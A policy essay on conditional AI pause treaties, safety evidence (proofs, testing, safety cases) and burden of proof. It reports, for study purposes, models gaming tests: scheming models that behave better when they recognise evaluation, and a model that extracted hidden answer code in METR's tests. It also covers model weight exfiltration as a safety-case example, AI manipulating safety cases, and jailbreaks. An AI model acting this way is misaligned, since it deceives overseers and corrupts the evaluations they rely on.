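### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed its treaty in a 2024 article in *Time*. Scholefield and colleagues developed it into a list of provisions in a paper the following year. The Observatory's announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, describes the paper as a proposal to pause AI when AI safety institutes determine that its risks have become unacceptable.

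The Observatory built on a 2024 policy paper in *Science*, in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended "if-then commitments", which AI companies' safety policies also rely on. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer that promises stronger security and monitoring if its model can meaningfully help novices make weapons of mass destruction. Under the treaty, a public institute would decide whether a condition had been met, and governments would enforce the required response.

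It would work like this:

1. The institutes choose a compute threshold. A training run that crosses it has to undergo testing but doesn't have to stop. Scholefield and colleagues don't suggest a figure.
2. During training, the institutes or other public bodies test the model at intervals that the institutes approve. They get at least partial access to its inner workings.
3. Auditors, who could come from accredited private firms, check the developer's security and how it manages risk.
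4. If the institutes determine that the model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, loss of control or another malfunction, governments must ensure that its development is paused.

The 2024 article describes a wider halt than the 2025 provisions. Under the article's proposal, countries would stop all potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The provisions mention only the model that the institutes found dangerous, so a competitor could presumably keep training a similar model until the institutes had tested it too.

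The provisions contain no rule for ending a pause. Presumably the developer would change the model, the institutes would test it again, and work would resume if they no longer considered the risk unacceptable. The institutes could also require a safety case showing that risks are below a stated level. The article suggested allowing labs to develop general AI if they could show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, a figure the Observatory took from the safety threshold for nuclear reactors. That condition is definite, but nobody can yet measure such a small risk for an AI system.

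The choice of judges may cause trouble between countries. Scholefield and colleagues note that China had no official safety institute when they wrote, although five Chinese institutions together did comparable work. They also note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. Chinese officials would then have to trust an American institute's finding that an American model was safe, and vice versa. The provisions don't cover what happens if institutes disagree.

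### One model under a ceiling and a trigger

Suppose a company has trained a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP and wants to continue to 3 × 10^27. Testers fear that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. They recruit 40 people with no laboratory training and give them a harmless task that involves similar skills. Six of the 20 people who use the model succeed, compared with three of the 20 who work without it. The model may have doubled their chances, but with groups this small the difference could easily be luck.

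Under Aguirre's plan, the company has to stop at 10^27 FLOP. The agency has no reason to raise the limit, because an ambiguous trial falls far short of a provable guarantee. Under Miotti and Wasil's cap, the model would not have existed to be tested, because training it took 900 times the compute the cap allows.

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the company can continue training the model. The institutes haven't determined that the model poses an unacceptable risk, so no government has to pause the training. The institutes can order a larger trial, but training continues while they recruit participants.

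| Test result | Aguirre's ceiling | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous | Training stops at 10^27 FLOP | Training pauses |
| Inconclusive | Training stops at 10^27 FLOP | Training continues |
| Reassuring | Training stops at 10^27 FLOP unless the limit rises | Training continues |

As the provisions stand, only a finding of danger requires a pause, so the company could continue after the trial with 40 people, which would leave the institutes unable to determine whether the model's risk is acceptable. Scholefield and colleagues may not have intended this. Just before the sentence about pausing, they write that the institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk". If that were a condition for continuing, the company would have to stop, and the treaty would become a licensing system.

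The ceiling can also be more permissive than a halt triggered by evidence. If the company planned to stop at 9 × 10^26 FLOP and the trial showed clear danger, Aguirre's ceiling wouldn't affect it. He would rely on other rules, including a safety case before release for any system that is highly capable, general and autonomous.

### Why a trigger might be cheaper and easier to agree on

A trigger stops only models that someone has found to be dangerous, while a compute limit stops harmless ones too. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* does not yet consider today's frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense, though its limits would forbid training new ones like them. If dangerous AI is decades away, a compute limit would block useful systems for all that time, while a trigger would impose little burden beyond testing.

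Governments could sign such a treaty without agreeing on how close the danger is. One that dismisses the risk of extinction could sign because it expects the pause never to happen, while one that expects a crisis within two years could sign because it expects the pause to be needed. The British and American AI safety institutes have some practice at looking for evidence of danger, since they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

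A treaty with a trigger can be easy to sign but hard to keep. When the institutes announced their finding, a company would have a very valuable model, and its government might believe that a rival was close behind. Aguirre warns that once developers have spent heavily on a system, there is enormous pressure to use it and a risk that someone leaks or steals it. Under a ceiling, a government gives up a model that doesn't exist yet, which is probably easier. Supporters of a trigger could answer that few governments will accept a ceiling without clearer evidence of danger, and that a weaker treaty may do more good than a stricter one that few governments sign.

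### Tests that miss, and pauses that come too late

A trigger works only if the tests find the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe, a limitation that Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge. Someone also has to decide in advance what counts as too dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds that companies haven't defined the thresholds for these "tripwire capabilities" well and generally don't specify the tests that would detect the capabilities. Many existing tests involve tasks far easier than those involved in causing a catastrophe. A model that passes an easy test of biological knowledge may still be useless to a terrorist, so a government would struggle to justify a pause based on that result.

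Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, proposes that testers first ask what result would persuade policymakers and the public to stop a project, and then design a test that could produce it. His example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with AI's help. A large trial would make the trigger for a halt much more credible, but it would be slow, and the model would keep improving in the meantime.

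Even a test that works may come too late. A reader of the *Time* article asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to be able to stop there. Frequent tests during training would help, especially with Aguirre's proposed chips, which would stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission. But the Observatory itself has warned that after another breakthrough, developers might reach human-level AI within a few months of training, so tests every six months could miss the whole process.

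A pause also leaves the dangerous model in existence, and governments would then have to monitor its use, as Scher warned in his talk. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that never training such a model would be far less burdensome. This is a good argument for a compute limit if the limit is below the point where models become dangerous, but nobody knows where that point is. Miotti and Wasil's limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's, and if Aguirre's is too high, it would also allow a dangerous model to be trained.

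A treaty could combine both approaches by requiring tests for every model above 10^25 FLOP and banning training above 10^27 FLOP. Developers could then build useful systems between those limits, and a danger that the tests missed would matter less because the models couldn't get much bigger. The drafters would still have to decide whether an inconclusive test result stops a model below the 10^27 limit.

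## What evidence could show that an AI system is safe

A developer who wants to end or avoid a halt needs to give decision-makers evidence of safety, such as a mathematical proof, a record of tests, or a safety case that combines these with other arguments. The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires agreement among experts, but the experts would still need such evidence to base their judgement on.

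### Proving that an AI is safe

The most ambitious scheme for proof comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Their scheme has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen in the world as a result of anything the AI might do.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
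- The verifier uses the world model to check whether the AI meets the specification. It produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability that the AI will break the specification.

The verifier can check either the AI itself or each output before it takes effect. Checking outputs does not require anyone to understand the AI.

Each part can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options:

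| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited |
| Specification | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by another AI | Comprehensive rules that people have written in formal logic |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |

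"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks methods of verifying an AI system's safety on a scale from 0 to 10. It puts improvised tests at level 1 and a standard set of tests at level 2, and counts only levels 8 to 10 as giving strong guarantees.

One argument that theory is worth the effort draws on the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while fewer than 0.4 per cent of modern bridges fail per decade. But bridge engineers also had many collapses to learn from.

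### A valid proof and an overdose

An AI system can hurt someone even if a proof about it is correct. Suppose an AI controls a pump that gives a hospital patient up to 10 milligrams of a painkiller once an hour. The drug is dangerous if the patient has more than 20 milligrams in the body.

1. The world model assumes that the body clears half of the drug every hour.
2. The specification requires that the amount in the body never exceed 20 milligrams.
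3. The verifier reasons that if the patient has at most 20 milligrams after one dose, at most 10 remain an hour later. The next dose adds at most 10, so the total is again at most 20. The patient starts with none, so the limit always holds.

The proof works for any AI, even a malicious one, because it relies only on the pump's maximum dose.

Now the hospital connects the pump to a patient with failing kidneys, who clears only a tenth of the drug each hour. If the AI gives the full dose every time, the patient has 10 milligrams in their body after the first dose, 19 after the second and 27.1 after the third. Every step of the proof is still valid, but its world model left out kidney disease.

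The hospital could use a more cautious model, which assumes only that the body clears at least a tenth of the drug each hour. The pump's maximum dose would then have to be 2 milligrams, because 18 of the 20 milligrams might remain from the hour before. This proof covers both patients. But a patient with healthy kidneys could never have more than 4 milligrams in the body, which may be too little to relieve the pain. The proof would fail if a nurse gave the patient the same drug as a tablet.

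Dalrymple and colleagues would include the chance of such errors in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality over n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

This probability falls quickly for a system that acts often. With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, it is about 92 per cent after a day, 55 per cent after a week and practically zero after a year. These figures are lower limits, so the system may do much better, but a regulator couldn't count on that. Someone also has to estimate ε, which a proof inside the model can't supply.

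### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a bolder argument a year earlier. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, called proof the only path to AGI that people can be sure of controlling. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. A hostile AI that is smarter than people will probably find any weakness that a lesser safety measure leaves open.
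2. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible.
3. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. People can therefore let an AI they don't trust write the proof, and check it with a simple program they do trust.
4. If chips and machines refused to run any code without such a proof, even a hostile AI would have to stay within the limits.

In their 2023 paper "Provably Safe Systems", Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro doubt that anyone could verify a neural network such as a language model, because its inner workings are too messy. They would use neural networks to discover useful methods, then have AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code with a proof attached. In their example, terrorists want AI to help them make and release a virus. The software that designs molecules, the machine that makes DNA and the drones that would spread the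 virus would each be built to work only when given a proof of safety.

The third step is sound and is the plan's most attractive feature. The second is true only relative to a world model, as the pump example shows. The first step also counts against the plan, because an AI clever enough to find every weakness would look for whatever the world model left out.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, criticised both papers along these lines. His main example is the computer that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs wouldn't make the landing software fail. They had no such guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer wouldn't short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk.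 If that is right, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to 40.

Biology is harder still. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus harmless, someone would have to simulate years in the life of a whole human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly pointed out that biologists don't know what about 40 per cent of human RNA does.

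One reader objected that Dickson had attacked a claim Dalrymple and colleagues never made. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences rather than a simulated body. The objection seems right, but such a machine could still make a dangerous virus that wasn't on the list.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple's co-author Nora Ammann, argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as everything it implies is true, as with the cautious assumption about the kidneys. A proof can be useful without ruling an event out, by establishing that its chance is at most 1 per cent. Ammann would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a safer backup if the world stops matching the model. In the hospital, the pump would stop if a blood test showed that the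 drug was building up.

A critic who commented on Ammann's post called the idea of useful models of this kind "risible" and added that monitoring would be pointless if people had a guarantee. The second remark is unfair, because monitoring protects against errors in the world model, which no proof can rule out. But monitoring helps only if there is time to react, as when a blood test catches a slow overdose. If an AI's first serious mistake is irreversible, the backup will start too late to prevent the harm.

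The successes these writers discuss involve systems much simpler than a frontier model. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, an operating system core with roughly 10,000 lines of code, which took "gargantuan effort" to verify. Chip designers have used formal proof for decades, but they mostly apply it to parts of a chip and test the whole with random inputs. Nobody appears to have proved anything comparable about a frontier model, which can have hundreds of billions of weights.

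AI has become much better at mathematics since 2023, so finding proofs may soon be easy. But people will still have to specify what to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" because they are hard to specify, and would start with easier ones. Dalrymple and colleagues say it is difficult even to define what it means for a chatbot never to give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A rough definition is risky because a capable AI may satisfy its wording while still doing harm.

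Proof may be more useful for enforcing a halt than for ending one. The easier things to build, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, include AI chips that provably work only in certain places or for a limited time. Aguirre's plan, in which chips stop working unless a regulator renews their permission, depends on such hardware.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Testing doesn't need a world model. A tester runs the system many times and counts the failures. If there are none, the failure rate is probably low, and the tester can work out how low with a short calculation.

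Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

The tester wants the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced this clean record. By convention, "plausibly" means with a chance of at least 5 per cent, so

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p. So np is about 3, and

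p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would occur less than one time in 20.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A single failure in 3 million trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million.

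Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles, but this is true only in a weak sense of "probably". A car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. A tester who wanted 95 per cent confidence would need three million miles without a failure.

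Even a failure rate of one in a million conversations may be too high, since a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day would fail 100 times a day. Catastrophic risks call for much lower limits. The Existential Risk Observatory suggested a limit of 0.002 per cent a year on the risk of losing control of an AI. To show this by testing alone, a developer would need 150,000 years of operation without a loss of control. Running 150,000 copies for a year wouldn't be enough, because the copies would share the same flaws and so wouldn't be independent tests. A failed trial could also cause the catastrophe, so testers have to use harmless substitutes and argue that the results apply to the real danger.

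The rule also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of how people will use the system. Suppose one strange sentence makes a model ignore all its safety rules. Three million ordinary requests would almost certainly not include it, but one determined user might find it and post it online. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Red-teaming finds more of these weaknesses, but its attempts aren't a random sample of ordinary use, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply to them. If a red team finds nothing, a different team or one with more time might still find a weakness.

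### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, worked with OpenAI on a training method meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. Its paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, on written rules against deception. They then ran 26 tests in which the models had some reason to lie, sabotage work or hide their abilities. The rate of secret rule-breaking fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

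After the training, both models more often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and further experiments on o3 showed that such reasoning made it break the rules less. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests, as OpenAI acknowledges. The researchers also found that during a separate OpenAI training run, meant to improve capabilities and without any safety training, the share of test samples in which the model wrote that it was being evaluated rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent.

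If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results become less accurate as it recognises more of the tests. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.8 per cent, which is close to the real rate. If it recognises 99.9 per cent of them, they will measure 0.001 per cent. Running more trials would make the testers more confident in that figure without bringing it closer to the real rate.

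Apollo Research found that models in 2025 often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly, and sometimes broke the rules even when they guessed right. It didn't think these models were capable of the most worrying kinds of deception. However, the 20.6 per cent figure includes only cases where the model wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

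### Three readings of one model

Tests of what a model can do have run into trouble as well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures their "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

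| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. If a treaty paused any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, whether it paused this model would depend on a scoring rule.

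METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the general trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was probably reasonable, but it was an expert judgement based partly on the developer's own data.

METR also found it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. A release condition based only on visible misbehaviour could therefore pass a model that hides it. METR thinks an ordinary evaluation before release can't determine whether a model is doing this, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

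### What a safety case contains

Neither proof nor testing covers everything a regulator would want to know, so developers have begun to combine them in safety cases. A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. As *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines it, the claim is that a system's chance of causing a catastrophe in a stated setting and period is below some limit, such as 0.1 per cent.

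A small part of one might look like this:

- Claim: our coding assistant will not copy its own weights out of our servers this year.
- Argument: the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and the servers can send out at most 1 gigabyte a day. Copying the weights would take almost three years.
- Evidence: the network settings, the traffic records, and a report by hired hackers who tried to exceed the limit and failed.

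A reviewer can challenge any part of this argument. The traffic records might be incomplete, or the hackers might not be skilled enough. If the assistant has permission to edit the network settings, the argument fails even when all the evidence is accurate, because the assistant could raise the limit. The company would then have to remove the permission or show that the assistant wouldn't misuse it.

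Clymer and colleagues propose that a developer making a complete safety case describe the system and its setting, list the unacceptable outcomes, and justify any assumptions about the setting. The developer would then assess each part of the system, and finally how the parts could cause harm together. It could also assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities, much as nuclear engineers do.

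They divide the arguments that a developer might use into four types:

- Inability: the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. Testers design tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, train the model to do them, and show that it still fails.
- Control: the system might be able to cause one, but barriers prevent it. The limit on the company's servers is an argument of this type.
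- Trustworthiness: the system could cause one despite the barriers, but it consistently behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers that are at least as reliable as human experts judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more capable. Arguments from inability are the most straightforward, but they stop working once a model can do the dangerous tasks. To argue that a model is trustworthy, the developer has to show that it isn't just behaving well until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave, and Clymer and colleagues think this will probably take fundamental research. Deference has the same difficulty, because someone must first show that the AI advisers are trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments for practicality, how much confidence they can give, and how well they would work for very powerful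 AI, and none got full marks on all three.

The developer writes the safety case and wants the reviewer to accept it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also consider a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. They also suggest that auditors keep checking the safety case after release and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it.

A safety case is also harder to trust if the developer's own AI helps to write it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) warns that an AI agent inside a company could manipulate the case, make it too complex for anyone to follow, or create pressure to accept it. The paper recommends that the case address how far reviewers can rely on anything the system produced, and that decision-makers take tests of whether they understand the argument.

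### How a real case did

Anthropic has published several reports that work much like safety cases. In one from February 2026, it argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR reviewed this part of the report with access to some confidential material, and concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

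METR had reviewed a separate Anthropic report, about sabotage by the same model, more favourably. It found the evidence generally clear, though it wanted more analysis in places. Outside reviewers can therefore tell a better case from a worse one, which supports the method. But METR's review of the February report did not appear until May. METR cannot block a release, but a regulator that required an adequate case beforehand would have had to keep the model off the market, at least until Anthropic improved the argument.

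The criticism doesn't show that the model was dangerous, because a poor argument can have a true conclusion. Claims that a risk is "very low" are also hard to check. In 2025, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by two earlier models as "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2025). A reviewer can't tell from those words whether the risk is below 0.1 per cent.

Outside review isn't yet routine even at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an external review of the August 2026 risk report but hadn't.

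### Which evidence could meet which standard

PauseAI would allow a large training run only if its safety "can be guaranteed". Taken literally, this standard rules out testing, because a model can't be tested before it is trained and no number of passed tests can show that its failure rate is zero. A proof could guarantee only the properties in its specification, and only as far as its model of the world is accurate. A developer might set up a verifier before training and let the new model act only through it. The guarantee would then cover what passes through the verifier, but the developer would still need other evidence that the model couldn't get around it. A safety case could satisfy PauseAI only if "guaranteed" means that an agency is willing to vouch for the system.

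The 2023 open letter asked for systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A safety case suits this standard best because a reviewer can weigh different kinds of evidence, as a jury does, especially when there is also an opposing risk case. Test results alone might be enough for a narrow system that does the same job every day, such as sorting letters, but they wouldn't be enough for a general model that may recognise the tests. Anthropic's February argument about automated research would presumably have failed this standard, since METR's doubts about it seem reasonable.

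ControlAI's "bounded" standard requires a robust argument that a system won't use certain capabilities. A narrow system such as the medical scanner can already meet this standard, and a proof could strengthen the argument. For a weak general model, tests could support an argument that it lacks those capabilities. A more capable model would need barriers to stop it from using them, and ControlAI might not accept barriers as meeting the standard. If it doesn't, the developer would have to argue that the model is trustworthy, and nobody yet knows how to do that convincingly for a model that can tell when people are testing it.

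## Who has to prove what

Officials will often have to decide about a frontier model on unclear evidence. A rule for such cases has to settle three questions:

- Who must produce the evidence?
- How strong must it be?
- What happens if it is inconclusive?

A law can require one side to produce evidence but have the other side lose if that evidence is unclear. For example, it can make a developer hand over its test results but require the government to show that those results justify a halt.

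### Four failures in 5,000 attempts

Suppose a regulator allows a model to help with requests to make a dangerous virus in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts. Testers make 5,000 independent attempts, and the model helps in four of them. That rate, 0.8 in 1,000, is just below the limit, but a model exactly at the limit would help four times or fewer in about 44 per cent of such tests.

The developer and the regulator agree to use the conventional 95 per cent confidence level. Whoever carries the burden of proof needs a result that would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time if the model were exactly at the limit.

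| Failures | What the test shows | If the developer carries the burden | If the regulator carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | The rate is below the limit | Release | Release |
| 2 to 9 | Inconclusive | No release | Release |
| 10 or more | The rate is above the limit | No release | No release |

With four failures, the result is inconclusive, and whether the model goes on sale depends only on who bears the burden of proof. A model with half the permitted failure rate would get an inconclusive result about 71 per cent of the time, and would then be blocked if the burden were on the developer. A model with twice the permitted rate would get one about 46 per cent of the time, and would then be released if the burden were on the regulator.

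More attempts would narrow the inconclusive range, but a stricter standard widens it, to between 1 and 11 failures at 99 per cent confidence. Demanding very strong evidence therefore makes a law more cautious only if developers have to prove safety; if the regulator has to prove danger, the same demand protects developers.

### When permission pays

To choose between these two errors, a regulator has to compare their costs. Suppose that permitting a model brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it is not, and that the probability that it is unsafe is p. Refusing permission brings neither. The expected value of permission is

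(1 − p)B − pL

This is positive when

p < B/(B + L)

If the loss is as large as the benefit, permission has a positive expected value as long as p, the probability of the loss, is below 50 per cent. If the loss is 10 times the benefit, p must be below about 9 per cent, and if it is 1,000 times, below about 0.1 per cent.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would write something close to this rule into law. Under Representative Jay Obernolte's draft of 22 July, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Read literally, the draft could treat a substantial chance of killing 60 people as acceptable if the model's anticipated economic benefits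 were large enough.

The rule changes when waiting is also an option. Suppose a delay costs C in postponed benefits and lowers the risk from p to q. Waiting is then better than immediate permission when

(p − q)(B + L) > C

If L is 1,000 times B and the delay loses a tenth of B, waiting is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points. If research has stalled and the risk isn't falling, waiting gains nothing and still loses part of B, however high the risk is. Permitting the model may still be wrong in that case, but withholding permission would then be a refusal rather than a delay.

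Experts often disagree about p. Suppose one puts it at 0.01 per cent and another at 10 per cent, when the limit is 0.1 per cent. A regulator who gives the higher estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right should still use the weighted average, about 0.11 per cent, which is over the limit. When the possible loss is this large, a small minority of worried experts can push the estimate over the limit. Their opponents can fairly object that anyone could then block a technology by naming a high enough number, so a regulator needs a way to check the reasons behind each estimate.

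An irreversible loss makes waiting more valuable, because a regulator can't correct the mistake afterwards. Suppose p is 0.05 per cent, half the limit, and L is 1,000 times B. Permission is worth about half of B, so the rule favours granting it. But if a year's study could show for certain whether the model is safe, at a cost of a tenth of B, waiting would be worth about nine-tenths of B. With a reversible loss, the regulator could learn much the same by releasing the model and recalling it at the first sign of harm.

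### The case for putting the burden on developers

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose that developers make a positive case that their activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. They point out that this is normal for dangerous products and even for infants' cribs. Their examples of limits include:

- 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, or for a widespread loss of control;
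- 1 in 10,000 for a major threat from misinformation;
- 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

Under the decision rule, a limit of 1 in 100,000 makes sense if the loss is about 100,000 times the benefit. Wasil and colleagues offer the figures only as illustrations and give no time period. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is much greater than a risk of 1 in 100,000 over a model's whole life, so a regulator would have to specify which it meant.

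The developer would support its case with evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training. It would also have to show that it protects its systems from theft, has a sound safety culture and can respond to an emergency. One of the tests Wasil and colleagues propose deals with models that behave well only when someone is watching. Testers would prepare perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive, and choose situations in which all 100 behave identically. The developer would have to pick out the deceptive ones by examining their internals. Passing would be good evidence that the developer's tools can detect at least the kinds of deception in the test. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no finding from research on models' inner mechanisms that could meaningfully strengthen a developer's case.

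They also quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights, and Feynman wrote that the survival of those flights was "no guarantee" about the next one. If the people who want to stop a launch bear the burden of proof, a run of lucky escapes can look like evidence of safety.

There are three main reasons to put the burden of proof on developers. They have the relevant information, since they have the weights, the training data and the staff who built the model. They create the risk, which falls mostly on people who never agreed to it. They also take the profit, so they can afford the tests.

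The argument from information is the strongest because it also concerns incentives. A company gains by not looking for danger when a regulator has to prove it, but loses by not looking when the company itself has to prove safety. The company may still run many tests and report only the favorable results, so the regulator would have to choose some of the tests or run them itself.

The argument from profit is weaker. A company that cures a disease keeps only part of the benefit, and patients get the rest. A company that bears the whole burden of proof might therefore give up on a useful product that was expensive to test.

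Stuart Russell, who signed the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, has argued for years that developers should have to show that their systems are safe. He sees a developer's not knowing how to do this as a reason to withhold permission rather than relax the requirement.

### Can precaution forbid everything?

The precautionary principle says, roughly, that people should hold back from an activity that might cause serious harm even if nobody has proved that it will. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw the review of federal regulations under President Obama, criticised strong versions of it in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that precautions, including regulation, carry risks too, so a principle that forbids anything possibly harmful also forbids the precautions. A halt on AI might delay a cure for cancer or give an advantage to a more reckless country, so its proponents couldn't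 meet a requirement to prove that it would do no harm.

This is a good argument against a blanket principle, but a weaker one against a halt on a few very large projects. Supporters of such a halt can accept that both choices are risky and compare them, as the decision rule does. Sunstein himself favours special precautions against catastrophes, including some whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators also count the cost of the precautions. The dispute is therefore still over how large L, B and p are.

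Another objection is that a developer can't prove a negative, such as that a model will never help a terrorist. Wasil and colleagues avoid the literal problem by asking for a risk below a limit rather than zero risk. But their limits for the worst risks are so low that testing alone couldn't establish that a model meets them, as with any rare catastrophe. Supporters can reply that if nobody can show that the chance of a disaster is below 1 in 1,000, nobody knows that it is. That is a serious worry about a superintelligence, but the same could have been said of the printing press, so the reply only works if there is some independent reason to think that the technology could cause a disaster. Most of the argument about AI is over whether there is such a reason.

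### The people who die waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed case that delay would harm people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier work did much to make extinction from AI a subject of serious study. He compares building advanced AI to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which Russell and others have used. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

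His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

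This is the same decision rule with different stakes. Each person gains 1,360 years if the launch succeeds and loses 40 if it fails, so B/(B + L) is 1,360/1,400, or 97 per cent. Someone who thinks the loss is 1,000 times the benefit gets 0.1 per cent from the same formula. The gap comes mostly from what each side counts. Bostrom includes only people who already exist, while many supporters of a halt also count everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. The 97 per cent limit also depends heavily on the medicine working. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 per cent.

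Even if a high risk is acceptable on Bostrom's assumptions, waiting can be better than launching at once, because the risk may fall in the meantime. In his model, a person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any given year. If the risk from a launch is 20 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it brings that risk below about 18 per cent. If the risk is only 1 per cent, a whole year's delay can't be worthwhile, because even removing the risk would save fewer people than would die during that year.

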